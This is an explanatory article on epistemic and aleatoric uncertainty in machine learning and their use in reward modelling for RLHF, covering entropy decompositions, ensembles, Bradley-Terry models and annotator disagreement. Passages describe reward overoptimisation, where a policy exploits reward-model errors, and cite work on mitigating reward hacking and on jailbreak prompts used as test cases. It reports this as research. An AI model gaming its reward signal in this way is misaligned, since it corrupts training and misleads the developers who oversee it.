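# Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in AI Alignment Methods

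## What separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, and how is each measured?

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a model's lack of knowledge about the process that produces the outcomes. Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty about an outcome that would remain even if the model knew the true probabilities. Risk engineers have used this distinction for decades, and machine-learning researchers adopted it in the 2010s. It matters in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, because training often relies on a limited number of human judgements. When a model gives two answers equal odds, its developers want to know whether more judgements would change that.

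A single probability doesn't show how much is known about the process behind it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate this with two coins. Someone has flipped the first coin many thousands of times and found it fair, so the probability of heads on the next flip is 1/2. The second comes from a maker of trick coins, and its chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally plausible. Averaging over those values also gives 1/2, so nobody can tell from this probability which coin is being flipped.

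If the trick coin lands heads once, Bayes' rule moves its probability of heads from 1/2 to 2/3, while the fair coin's stays at 1/2. After 50 heads and 50 tails, the trick coin's probability of heads is back at 1/2, and little epistemic uncertainty about its bias remains. The next flip is still as unpredictable as the first, but the uncertainty about it is now almost all aleatoric.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example of uncertainty that involves no chance, which is whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili would give each answer a probability of 1/2, and a dictionary would resolve the uncertainty.

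### Where the terms come from

"Aleatoric" comes from the Latin *alea*, the rolling of dice, and "epistemic" from the Greek *episteme*, knowledge (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025, *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*). Engineers, who mostly write "aleatory", needed the distinction because they had to ask experts for the probabilities of rare events. Machine-learning authors often cite Stephen Hora's 1996 paper on that practice for the distinction. PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, also draws on Hora in its guidance on interviewing experts. According to the guidance, how an analyst separates the two kinds can change the final uncertainty a great deal, because doubt about a shared parameter affects every member of a population in the same way.

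Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, point out that in engineering, epistemic uncertainty can make random events depend on one another. The fair coin lands heads ten times in a row with probability 1/1024, but the trick coin does so with probability 1/11, because the same unknown bias governs all ten flips. If heads stands for a pump failing, and ten identical pumps back each other up, the backups protect far less against an unknown failure rate they all share than against independent chance failures.

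Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeller foresees none. The classification therefore depends on the model. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues give the example of a coin toss, which counts as chance until somebody measures the coin's physical state well enough to predict how it will land. *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a National Academies Press chapter by a US panel on earthquake hazard, compares two ways to model earthquakes in a region. An analyst can treat them as arriving at random at a constant rate, or can model individual faults whose number, location and stress are all uncertain. Total uncertainty about future earthquakes is about the same in both models, but the epistemic share is much larger in the fault model because it includes more unknowns.

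In machine learning, the distinction also depends on the input features. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe two classes that overlap when the learner sees only one measurement of each object, so the labels in the overlap look random. Adding a second measurement separates the classes and removes the aleatoric uncertainty, but epistemic uncertainty rises because the learner now has a harder function to fit and needs more data. Any figure for aleatoric uncertainty therefore implicitly depends on the inputs and the class of models. Engineers still use both terms. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) treats the two kinds as coexisting and interacting.

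The distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty became popular in deep learning after *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) estimated both with neural networks that label objects and predict distances in photographs. Hüllermeier and Waegeman's 2019 survey is now a common reference for the definitions.

### Splitting the total in two

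To measure the parts separately one needs more than one prediction for the same input. Suppose there are M predictors, each giving a probability for a yes-or-no outcome. The usual measure of how unpredictable an outcome is, entropy, is in this case

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and falls to 0 as p approaches 0 or 1. The standard decomposition uses entropy twice:

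entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of the individual predictions + mutual-information term

The left side is total uncertainty. On the right, the average entropy represents the aleatoric part and the mutual information represents the epistemic part. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) explain why in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*. With one set of network weights fixed, any uncertainty left in the prediction is randomness that this version of the model attributes to the world. Averaging this uncertainty over the plausible sets of weights gives the aleatoric part. The rest of the total must come from not knowing which weights are right. It equals the mutual information between the outcome and the weights, which is how much one would expect to learn about the weights by seeing the outcome. It is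 never negative, because the entropy of the averaged prediction is at least the average entropy of the individual predictions.

If two predictors agree that an outcome has probability 0.5, their average forecast is 0.5, with an entropy of 1 bit. Each predictor's own entropy is also 1 bit, so the mutual-information term is 0. If the predictors instead output 0.1 and 0.9, each is fairly sure, but they contradict each other. The average forecast and its entropy stay the same, but each predictor's own entropy is only 0.47 bits, which leaves about 0.53 bits for the mutual-information term.

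Variance splits in the same way, through what statisticians call the law of total variance:

variance of the outcome = average of the variances that the predictors assign + variance of the predictors' means

The first term on the right is aleatoric and the second is epistemic. For a yes-or-no outcome scored 1 or 0, a predicted probability of p implies a variance of p(1 − p). The table shows both decompositions for the two pairs and for the trick coin before any flips, when every bias is equally plausible.

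| Case | Total entropy (bits) | Aleatoric part | Mutual-information term | Total variance | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictors at 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Predictors at 0.1 and 0.9 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Trick coin, all biases equally plausible | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.167 | 0.083 |

Entropy and variance rank the cases in the same order but give different proportions of epistemic uncertainty. For predictors at 0.1 and 0.9, the epistemic share is 53% by entropy and 64% by variance. For someone who knows nothing about the trick coin's bias, the epistemic part is still only 0.28 bits, because most of the possible biases would leave a single flip hard to predict. After the earlier example's 50 heads and 50 tails, the epistemic variance drops from 0.083 to about 0.002, while the total stays at 0.25.

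Depeweg and colleagues tested the entropy version on a toy problem with 750 points drawn from a curve. They concentrated the points at the two ends and in the middle, and varied the noise along the curve. The mutual-information term was high in the gaps with few points. Total uncertainty did not pick out those gaps because noise dominated it. On a simulated system called wet-chicken, the mutual-information term tracked data scarcity less closely. It was highest in a corner where the motion was hard to learn, although another corner had less data.

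Both decompositions measure disagreement among predictors, so they miss errors that all the predictors share. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) relates the variance version to the textbook breakdown of expected squared error into bias, variance and noise. Total uncertainty includes the variance and the noise but not the bias, which is the gap between the average prediction and the truth. If the true probability is 0.1 and every predictor outputs 0.9, the epistemic part is 0. A deeper objection is that the mutual-information term shouldn't be read as ignorance at all. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) calls it a potentially very inaccurate estimator of the uncertainty that more data would remove.

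### Where the predictions come from

An ordinary neural network gives one prediction per input, which isn't enough to estimate epistemic uncertainty. The simplest solution is an ensemble, a set of models trained for the same task, whose disagreement serves as the estimate. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) train five networks by default, each from different random weights and on the whole training set in a different random order. They found that this was enough to make the networks differ usefully. The traditional method of giving each network its own random resample of the data made results worse, presumably because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Each network minimises a proper scoring rule, a loss whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports its true belief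 (strictly proper if no other report does as well). Under logarithmic loss, for example, if an event happens 70% of the time, a forecaster who always reports 0.7 gets the lowest average loss. Minimising such a loss therefore trains each network to estimate aleatoric uncertainty.

Bayesian methods start from a prior, a probability distribution over hypotheses, which for a neural network are its possible weights. Updating the prior on the training data gives a posterior, in which weights that explain the data well have gained probability. Drawing several sets of weights from the posterior gives the multiple predictions needed for the decomposition. In some models the calculation is exact. For example, a Gaussian process, which puts a distribution over whole functions, has a formula for its predictive variance when the noise is Gaussian, and subtracting the noise variance leaves the epistemic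 part. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for neural networks, so researchers fit a simpler distribution to it, and the choice of approximation affects the split. Depeweg and colleagues compared several settings of their method with a slow sampling technique that they treat as the gold standard. One setting gave a similar decomposition, and others did not.

Dropout is an approximation of this kind that takes little compute. It switches off a random subset of a network's units at each training step, and engineers introduced it to stop networks from memorising their training data. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) kept it running at prediction time, so that repeated passes of the same input through the same network gave different outputs. They proved that training with dropout amounts to fitting an approximate posterior. In one test, networks extrapolated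 a record of atmospheric carbon dioxide far beyond the training data. The ordinary network predicted a nonsensical value with no sign of uncertainty. The network with dropout sampling also predicted a nonsensical value, but its outputs varied widely between passes. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues are sceptical of the Bayesian interpretation, because a real posterior must depend on the data and practitioners often fix the dropout rate without looking at the data. They think it is more plausible to see dropout as an ensemble whose members share weights.

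Kendall and Gal used 50 dropout passes for the epistemic part and gave the network an additional output for the aleatoric part. For each pixel of a photograph the network estimates a distance and also a variance σ². In its basic form the loss is

(squared error) / (2σ²) + ½ log σ²

A large σ² reduces the weight of the error but raises the logarithm, so the loss is lowest when σ² equals the typical squared error on similar inputs. The network can learn this without anyone labelling the images with their uncertainty. Kendall and Gal then trained on a quarter, a half and all of Make3D, a set of 400 training images with laser-measured distances. Average epistemic variance on test images fell from 7.73 to 4.38 to 2.78, while aleatoric variance hardly moved, at 0.51, 0.52 and 0.49. These results are consistent with the definitions. The pattern was less clear when they repeated the experiment on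 labelling road scenes, where the aleatoric measure rose from 0.106 to 0.156 and then fell to 0.111. The epistemic estimate can also be slow to compute, since on some network designs 50 passes take 50 times as long as one.

A more direct approach has the network output a second-order distribution, a probability distribution over probability distributions, in a single pass. For a yes-or-no outcome, this could be a curve over the possible values of p. A flat curve corresponds to the trick coin and a sharp spike at 1/2 to the fair one. For several classes, designers usually choose the Dirichlet family, which needs only one positive number per class. *Regression Prior Networks* (2020) does the same for numerical outcomes and derives a formula for the variance split, in which the epistemic part is 1/κ times the aleatoric part, where κ is a parameter of the second-order distribution.

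Such a network is difficult to train. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) distinguish three levels: observed outcomes, the probabilities behind them, and the learner's beliefs about those probabilities. The probabilities are not observed, but they have true values that can be estimated accurately from enough outcomes. The learner's beliefs have no true value to be compared with. A second-order distribution can at most be faithful, meaning that it matches what the learner's data and prior justify, and Bengs and colleagues argue that ordinary loss minimisation does not produce a faithful distribution.

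### Rewards learned from human comparisons

Much of the alignment work that uses these measures concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to turn a language model that merely continues text into an assistant. People see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use many thousands of such choices to train a reward model, which scores how good a response is. To get from choices to scores they need an assumption, and the common one is the Bradley-Terry model. The probability that a person prefers response A to response B is a sigmoid of the difference between the two rewards:

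P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

A score difference of 0 gives a 50% probability, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2.2 gives 90%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible, which again means minimizing logarithmic loss. Predictions depend only on score differences, so adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt would not change them.

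The reward model then stands in for the human judges. The policy, the model whose behaviour developers are training, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually add a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's output probabilities away from those of a reference model, typically the policy as it stood before this stage. The training objective becomes

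average reward − β × KL(policy, reference)

Here KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average over the policy's own responses of the logarithm of the policy's probability for a response divided by the reference model's. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty for diverging from the reference model.

The exact solution to this objective gives each response its probability under the reference model multiplied by e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Because the reward is in the exponent, small errors in the reward model can have large effects. With β = 0.1, a response that the reward model overrates by half a point becomes about 148 times as likely, relative to the alternatives, as its true quality warrants. Training in effect searches for responses that the reward model overrates. If it goes on long enough, the score keeps rising while the true quality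 falls, which researchers call overoptimisation. The KL penalty slows this down, but it penalises shifts towards well-tested responses as much as shifts towards responses unlike anything the human judges compared.

A single reward model's scores can't be used to distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty either. Equal scores for two responses might mean that people are evenly split or that the training comparisons contain nothing relevant, just as a probability of 1/2 fits both coins. Whether an even split among people counts as chance is a further problem. Using two reward models works somewhat better. If one scores A 2.2 points above B and the other scores B 2.2 points above A, their predicted probabilities that A is preferred are 0.9 and 0.1. This is the contradictory pair from the table, with 0.53 bits of mutual information. If both models score the responses equally, the mutual information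 is 0. A developer might then lower the scores of the disputed responses so that the policy has less to gain from them. This is a form of pessimism, which means lowering the estimated value of responses or actions when that estimate is uncertain.

### What each kind calls for

The distinction sometimes makes no difference to a decision. The National Academies panel gives the example of a bet on a coin flip. The uncertainty is entirely aleatoric before the flip and entirely epistemic afterward, while the coin is still covered, but a rational bettor should accept the same odds both times. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that Bayesians often argue against separating the two kinds because someone who has to decide with current knowledge needs only the total uncertainty.

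The argument fails when the decision can wait or the decision-maker can find something out, because ignorance is then a reason to get more information. Depeweg and colleagues derive the rule that the most informative input to label next is the one with the highest mutual-information term. Gal and Ghahramani suggest passing uncertain inputs to a person, as a post office might with an illegible postcode. For language models, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues recommend looking things up or asking the user. Their example is a request to write a post announcing a new postdoctoral position, which doesn't specify the length, audience or tone. The model could settle all three by asking the user, but not by refusing to answer.

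Further inquiry cannot reduce aleatoric uncertainty, so the sensible responses are to accept the odds or hedge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe classifiers that return no label when an input lies in a region with too little data. The classifiers return both labels when an input lies in a region that two classes share, so the user can prepare for either.

Ignorance can also justify hedging when the missing information will arrive only after the decision. The National Academies panel describes a building whose estimated earthquake hazard may change during its lifetime. The owner must pay for an expensive retrofit if the estimate rises past a regulatory limit, but gains little if it falls. An owner who expects the estimate to change therefore has reason to build stronger at the start than today's best estimate requires.

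## When people disagree about an answer, which kind of uncertainty is it?

Suppose half the annotators (the people who compare responses) prefer response A and half prefer response B. This split could have several causes. The next annotator's choice looks random, which suggests aleatoric uncertainty, but with some causes it would become predictable if the developers recorded who was judging or what the user wanted. A reward model can also predict 50% because it has learned nothing about the case. The table lists five possibilities.

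| Why the prediction is 50% | If the model sees only the prompt and the responses | If it also sees the annotator's identity or the context |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators find the responses equally good | Chance | Still chance |
| Annotators choose carelessly | Chance | Still chance, but the model can learn whose labels to discount |
| Two equal groups hold firm, opposite views | Chance | Mostly predictable for familiar annotators; ignorance about newcomers |
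| The better response depends on context missing from the data | Chance | Mostly predictable, after the model learns what the context changes |
| The model has not learned this kind of case | Ignorance | Still ignorance, with more to learn |

In the first four cases, the true probability given only the text is 50%, so even a model that outputs this probability can't predict the next label. Adding an input, such as the annotator's group, changes the true probability. If 90% of one group prefers A and only 10% of the other does, learning an annotator's group removes 0.53 bits of uncertainty about the label. The arithmetic is the same as for the two predictors at 0.1 and 0.9, with groups in place of models. But unlike two models that contradict each other, at least one of which must be wrong, two groups of people can disagree without anybody being wrong.

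Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it. By that test, a developer who could add a question to the labelling form should call uncertainty from missing context epistemic from the start.

Carelessness is also less simple than the table suggests. If every annotator prefers A but clicks at random 60% of the time, A wins 70% of the comparisons. Each label is still partly random, but more labels would reveal which response careful annotators prefer.

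### How often annotators disagree, and why

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual judgements behind two datasets whose publishers had released only aggregates. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, each judged by four annotators. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, with each response rated from 1 to 5 by three to five annotators. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. These figures leave out pairs where no annotator saw more than a slight difference. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

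The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and sorted the causes into ten types, allowing several per pair. Length was the most common, contributing to 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of those in HelpSteer2. Formatting contributed to 20% and 32%, and ambiguous prompts to 20% and 22%. For example, one ambiguous prompt asked the model to pretend to be a database server. One response was an introduction written as the server, and the other was a command prompt. The user could have wanted either. Errors in the responses, which annotators can miss or weigh differently, contributed to only 14% and 24%.

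Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from annotators' individual tastes rather than their mistakes. If so, someone who knew enough about the annotator or what the user meant could in principle predict much of it. However, the researchers inferred the causes themselves, since the annotators didn't give reasons, and the researchers agreed with one another only moderately (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58).

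### What a Bradley-Terry model makes of a split

A Bradley-Terry reward model gives each response only one number, so all five causes in the table lead to equal scores. When the split is less even, disagreement just shrinks the gap between the scores, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. For example, a gap of 0.4 corresponds to 60% preferring A. This could mean that everyone finds A very slightly better, or that 60% strongly prefer A and 40% strongly prefer B.

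*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley-Terry as a special case of random rewards, in which the difference between two rewards follows a logistic distribution with a scale of 1. Because the scale is the same for every pair, the model cannot mark one pair as more contentious than another. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing uncertainty-aware reward models, adopts the usual interpretation of this noise, in which only the label is random and the reward is deterministic, so any uncertainty about the reward is epistemic. This interpretation presupposes a single true reward even where two groups want opposite things.

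In principle, a Bradley-Terry model trained on every individual label should at least give similar scores to two responses when people disagree about which is better. But the models that Zhang and colleagues trained favoured one response about as strongly on these contested pairs as on pairs where people agreed. The researchers also tested whether a small score gap could identify contested pairs. They measured this by AUROC, which here is the probability that a contested pair has a smaller score gap than an agreed one. The models got between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

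### Distributional preference learning

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the labels but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, the criterion they applied and passing lapses of judgement. Its example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of the chatbot's users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose reading about the grants makes 80% of users worse off by 1 unit and the other 20% better off by 20. The average effect is a gain of 3.2 units, but users prefer the answer without the information in 80% of comparisons, so a Bradley-Terry model scores the answer with it 1.4 points lower.

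Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. This rule can overrule a majority. If 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, most prefer A to B. But the reward model scores B highest, because A wins 60% of its comparisons on average, while B wins 70% (40% against A and all of them against C). The larger group could get A scored highest by pretending to like B least, so reward models are open to tactical voting.

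They also prove that no algorithm that sees only comparisons can always recover the ranking by average benefit, because a comparison doesn't record how much the annotator cares. But the two rankings agree if the noise has the same distribution for every response. So carelessness spread evenly over the data does little harm to the ranking, while hidden groups with different stakes can reverse it.

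Their proposed remedy predicts a distribution of rewards for each response. One version outputs probabilities for a fixed list of reward values. The other outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and uses

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the sigmoid. Training makes the observed choices as probable as possible. The spread is supposed to represent hidden context alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues state that their method does not model uncertainty from limited data, and that the spread can remain even with infinite data. In the terms of the decomposition, it is an aleatoric estimate.

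They tested it on an Anthropic dataset in which half the comparisons record which response is more helpful and half record which is less harmful. Mixing the halves hides which question the annotator was answering. The test cases were jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, each with one safe response and one that complied.

| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers the jailbroken response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
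|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, ranked by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, ranked by 1% quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| List of values, ranked by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| List of values, ranked by 1% quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

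The distributional models did worse than the standard one when they ranked responses by mean reward. The improvement came from ranking responses by the 1% quantile, a pessimistic value that the reward exceeds with 99% probability. A jailbroken response is both helpful and harmful, so its predicted rewards spread widely and its 1% quantile is low. The models also detected that the data had been mixed. In the mean-and-variance version, the text explained 0.89 and 0.77 of the reward variance in the separate halves, but 0.53 in the combined data. The experiment measured only which response the reward models preferred and did not include training a chatbot with them.

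Disagreement caused by ordinary differences of taste is harder to detect than disagreement caused by two sets of instructions. When Zhang and colleagues applied the same mean-and-variance loss to their two datasets, its AUROC for detecting contested pairs was 0.55 and 0.57. Its accuracy at predicting preferences fell to 53% and 57%, around ten points below Bradley-Terry. Their own variant, which also learns from ties and from how strongly annotators preferred a response, matched Bradley-Terry's accuracy and raised the AUROC to 0.62 and 0.58. The best AUROC, 0.65 on HelpSteer2, came from a model that predicts the full distribution of five-point ratings, but it still misses many contested pairs.

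### Do predicted variances capture what they are meant to?

Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) try to estimate both kinds of uncertainty in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*. Their model, URM, is trained on numerical ratings of attributes such as helpfulness and coherence, and outputs a mean and a variance for each attribute. The variance represents aleatoric uncertainty. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, they use an ensemble of three URMs, called URME, and measure the largest gap between the members' rewards.

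Lou and colleagues tested the estimates on unfamiliar inputs, using multiplication problems with random numbers. The three models disagreed more on these than on familiar conversations, as they should, but the variance within a single URM also rose substantially. One published example, 233 × 6124 = 1,426,892, is correct, so annotators who checked it would have little reason to disagree. The supposedly aleatoric variance therefore reflected the model's ignorance. It is still useful for filtering out unreliable scores, as Lou and colleagues do, but it isn't a clean measure of human disagreement. The training data, HelpSteer2, may be part of the reason. Zhang and colleagues note that its original release averaged over annotators and excluded the most disputed samples, so URM had little human disagreement to learn from.

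The training loss matters too. URM normally maximises the likelihood of the ratings, which rewards a variance that matches their actual spread. Lou and colleagues also tried drawing a random reward from the predicted distribution and penalising its squared distance from the rating R. The expected loss is then

(μ − R)² + σ²

The second term is smallest at σ = 0 no matter how much people differ, so training shrinks the spread everywhere, in practice to around 0.01. Lou and colleagues interpret the remaining spread as a sign of how familiar the input is. Even so, this version scored higher on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models (92.9 against 91.7), so a good benchmark score is not evidence that a model's variance measures what its designers say it does.

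In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) train a reward model, PURM, to learn a mean and variance for each response's reward from ordinary comparisons. They average the Bradley-Terry probability over the possible rewards of both responses, and measure a response's uncertainty by the average overlap between its reward distribution and those of other responses. To simulate aleatoric uncertainty, they reversed a growing share of the training labels. PURM's uncertainty rose until half the labels were reversed, then fell because the reversed preference had become the consistent one. In the test of epistemic uncertainty, PURM's uncertainty was higher on unfamiliar material (mathematics, legal questions, and text in Chinese and Japanese) than on everyday chat.

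PURM passed both tests using a single measure, so a developer can't tell from a high value which kind of uncertainty is present. An ensemble of five Bradley-Terry models responded to neither test, and Sun and colleagues count both results against it. Its failure to respond to unfamiliar domains is a weakness, but its failure to respond to reversed labels is less clearly one, since with enough data, noisy labels shouldn't raise an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Under the overlap measure, two distributions with the same mean and variance overlap completely, however narrow they are. A response that the model confidently rates as average can therefore look uncertain because many others are average too.

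Comparisons alone also can't determine the size of a variance, because doubling every mean and standard deviation in the formula with Φ leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged, as Fang and colleagues point out. They add two labels per response, one for whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and one for whether it exceeds a high threshold. With thresholds at 0 and 1, a response that passes the first 84% of the time and the second 50% of the time must have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If it passes the first only 69% of the time and the second still 50%, the standard deviation is 2. With such labels from an AI judge, models trained on MultiPref reached 80.4% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 71.7% for Bradley-Terry, but on a second benchmark accuracy fell from 59.3% to 58.2%. Since the threshold labels came from AI systems, they don't show that the fitted variance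 matches the spread of human opinion.

Research on emotion labels offers a more direct check, because many people label the same item. For photographs of faces, *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) found rank correlations with annotators' disagreement of 0.66 for the aleatoric estimate and 0.59 for the epistemic estimate. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) compared averages for 23 emotion categories in text and found correlations of 0.49 to 0.56 on validation data and 0.34 to 0.42 on test data. The estimates track human disagreement loosely, and for the faces both kinds of uncertainty rose with it.

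### What a wrong classification costs

Developers who treat a disagreement about values as noise usually take a majority vote or let the reward model average it out. Policy training then exaggerates the result. In the Pell Grant example, 20% of users wanted the grant information and 80% preferred the alternative, which gives a score gap of 1.4. With the KL coefficient β at 0.1, the optimal policy's odds of giving the grant information rather than the alternative are about a million times lower than the reference model's.

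Replacing annotators with AI judges doesn't avoid the problem. Zhang and colleagues found that a language model acting as judge picked a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs that annotators disagreed about and 73% of the pairs they agreed on. When people had disagreed about whether a chatbot should refuse a request, the judge chose the complying response 68% of the time.

Penalising variance can hurt the minority further. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) treats annotator disagreement as aleatoric uncertainty and reduces the reward accordingly. This kind of caution helped with the jailbreaks, where a wide spread was a sign of possible harm, but it backfires with the grants. The 1% quantile of the benefit is −1 if the chatbot mentions the grants and 0 if it doesn't, so a cautious policy leaves them out. This spares most users a small annoyance but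 denies the rest a large gain.

The opposite mistake is to treat the disagreement as ignorance and collect more labels. If the population is evenly divided, 100 labels give its split to within about 5 percentage points (one standard error) and 10,000 to within half a point. More labels make the 50% estimate more precise, but they don't show that either response is preferred. Several labels for the same comparison can show that people disagree, but not why. To find out why, developers need to record who is judging or ask users what they meant. Some disagreements, such as whether to answer a risky request, will remain even then, and somebody has to choose a policy. Zhang and colleagues mention the option of refusing whenever any user thinks the model should refuse.

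## Does disagreement among reward models show what they do not know?

To find where a reward model has learned too little, developers usually train an ensemble of reward models and measure how much their scores differ. They assume the models agree where the training comparisons establish which response is better, and differ elsewhere because the data doesn't force them to agree. Knowing who judged a comparison can explain why people disagree, but it doesn't show where the reward model has learned too little.

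Disagreement among reward models can fail to show what they do not know, because the models may disagree about responses that the ensemble judges correctly and agree about responses that none of them has learned to judge.

### How developers make the members differ

A reward model usually starts as a language model pretrained on a large body of text. Developers replace its final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a score, and then fine-tune the network on human comparisons. They can introduce variety among reward models at any of these stages.

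| What differs between members | What they share |
|---|---|
| The pretraining run | The design of the network and the source of the text |
| The random seed for fine-tuning | The pretrained network they start from |
| The sample of comparisons | The pretrained network they start from |
| Low-rank adapters | The pretrained weights, which stay fixed |
| Small heads | The whole network below the heads |

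A low-rank adapter is a small set of extra weights that adjusts the layers of a network whose original weights stay fixed. A head is the last part of a reward model. It turns an embedding, the list of numbers the network uses to represent a text, into a score.

Developers mostly choose the options that need less computation and storage. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) needed 51 hours on four graphics processors to train one reward model, and 7 more to train an ensemble of ten heads on top of it. The shared network and its heads take up 9.34 gigabytes, whereas ten separate models would have taken up about 90.

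Ensemble members can also give the same response different scores while predicting the same preferences. Bradley-Terry predictions depend only on score differences, so if one member scores two responses 5 and 3, and another scores them −1 and −3, both predict that people will prefer the first response 88% of the time. Their scores for that response are still 6 points apart. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevent such offsets with a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores, which here would pull both members towards 1 and −1. *RewardUQ* calls this step crucial and often overlooked, since arbitrary offsets can inflate the standard deviation that developers read as uncertainty.

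### Ten heads on one network

Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, measured how inconsistent reward models are. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small language model, on a dataset of about 50,000 comparisons. They then attached nine more linear heads, froze the network and trained only the heads, which have 2,048 weights each. On four test sets from RewardBench, they calculated the variance of the ten scores for each preferred response. The median was above 3 and the mean above 4 in every set. A variance of 4 corresponds to a standard deviation of 2 points. A 2-point gap between two responses corresponds to an 88% preference for the higher-scoring one, compared with an even split when their scores are equal.

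Offsets could explain part of this, so Banerjee and Gopalan also measured the gap between each head's scores for the preferred and the rejected response. The gaps varied substantially too, which means the heads had learned different preferences, not just different zero points. Banerjee and Gopalan attribute the variation to limited data and the randomness of training.

This shows that the heads disagree, but not that they disagree most where they have learned least. On the test set of ordinary chat, the ensemble picked the preferred response 95.6% of the time, yet the median variance was still above 3. On a set of chat pairs chosen to be difficult, it was right only 44.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Testing whether disagreement is informative requires comparing it with the model's error on individual responses.

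### Disagreement and error

*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) made that comparison. Gleave and Irving trained reward models to score summaries of Reddit posts, using 92,858 comparisons that other researchers had collected from people. They also tested the models on 2,284 comparisons of news summaries, which were unfamiliar material. Every member of the ensemble began as a copy of the same pretrained language model, with 117 million, 417 million or 1.3 billion parameters. They gave each copy a new random final layer, then fine-tuned the whole network. To add variety, they trained each member on its own sample of the data, dropping each comparison with a probability of 50% and giving the rest double weight.

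The ensemble's averaged predictions were well calibrated, so when they gave a summary a 70% chance of being preferred, people preferred it about 70% of the time. Calibration improved with larger models and more data.

Gleave and Irving next used the ensemble for active learning, in which the algorithm chooses the comparisons that people should label. At each step it drew 16 comparisons at random and requested the label for the one it expected to be most informative, until it had 4,096 labels. They tried three rules for choosing:

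- take the comparison whose predicted probability is closest to 50%
- take the one on which the members' predicted probabilities vary most
- pick a member at random and take the comparison that it scores highest

None of the rules did significantly better than choosing comparisons at random. Gleave and Irving attribute the first rule's failure to pairs of summaries between which people choose almost at random. The rule selects for total uncertainty, so it keeps picking these pairs, although their labels teach the model little. The second rule should have avoided this problem, since it selects only for disagreement between ensemble members.

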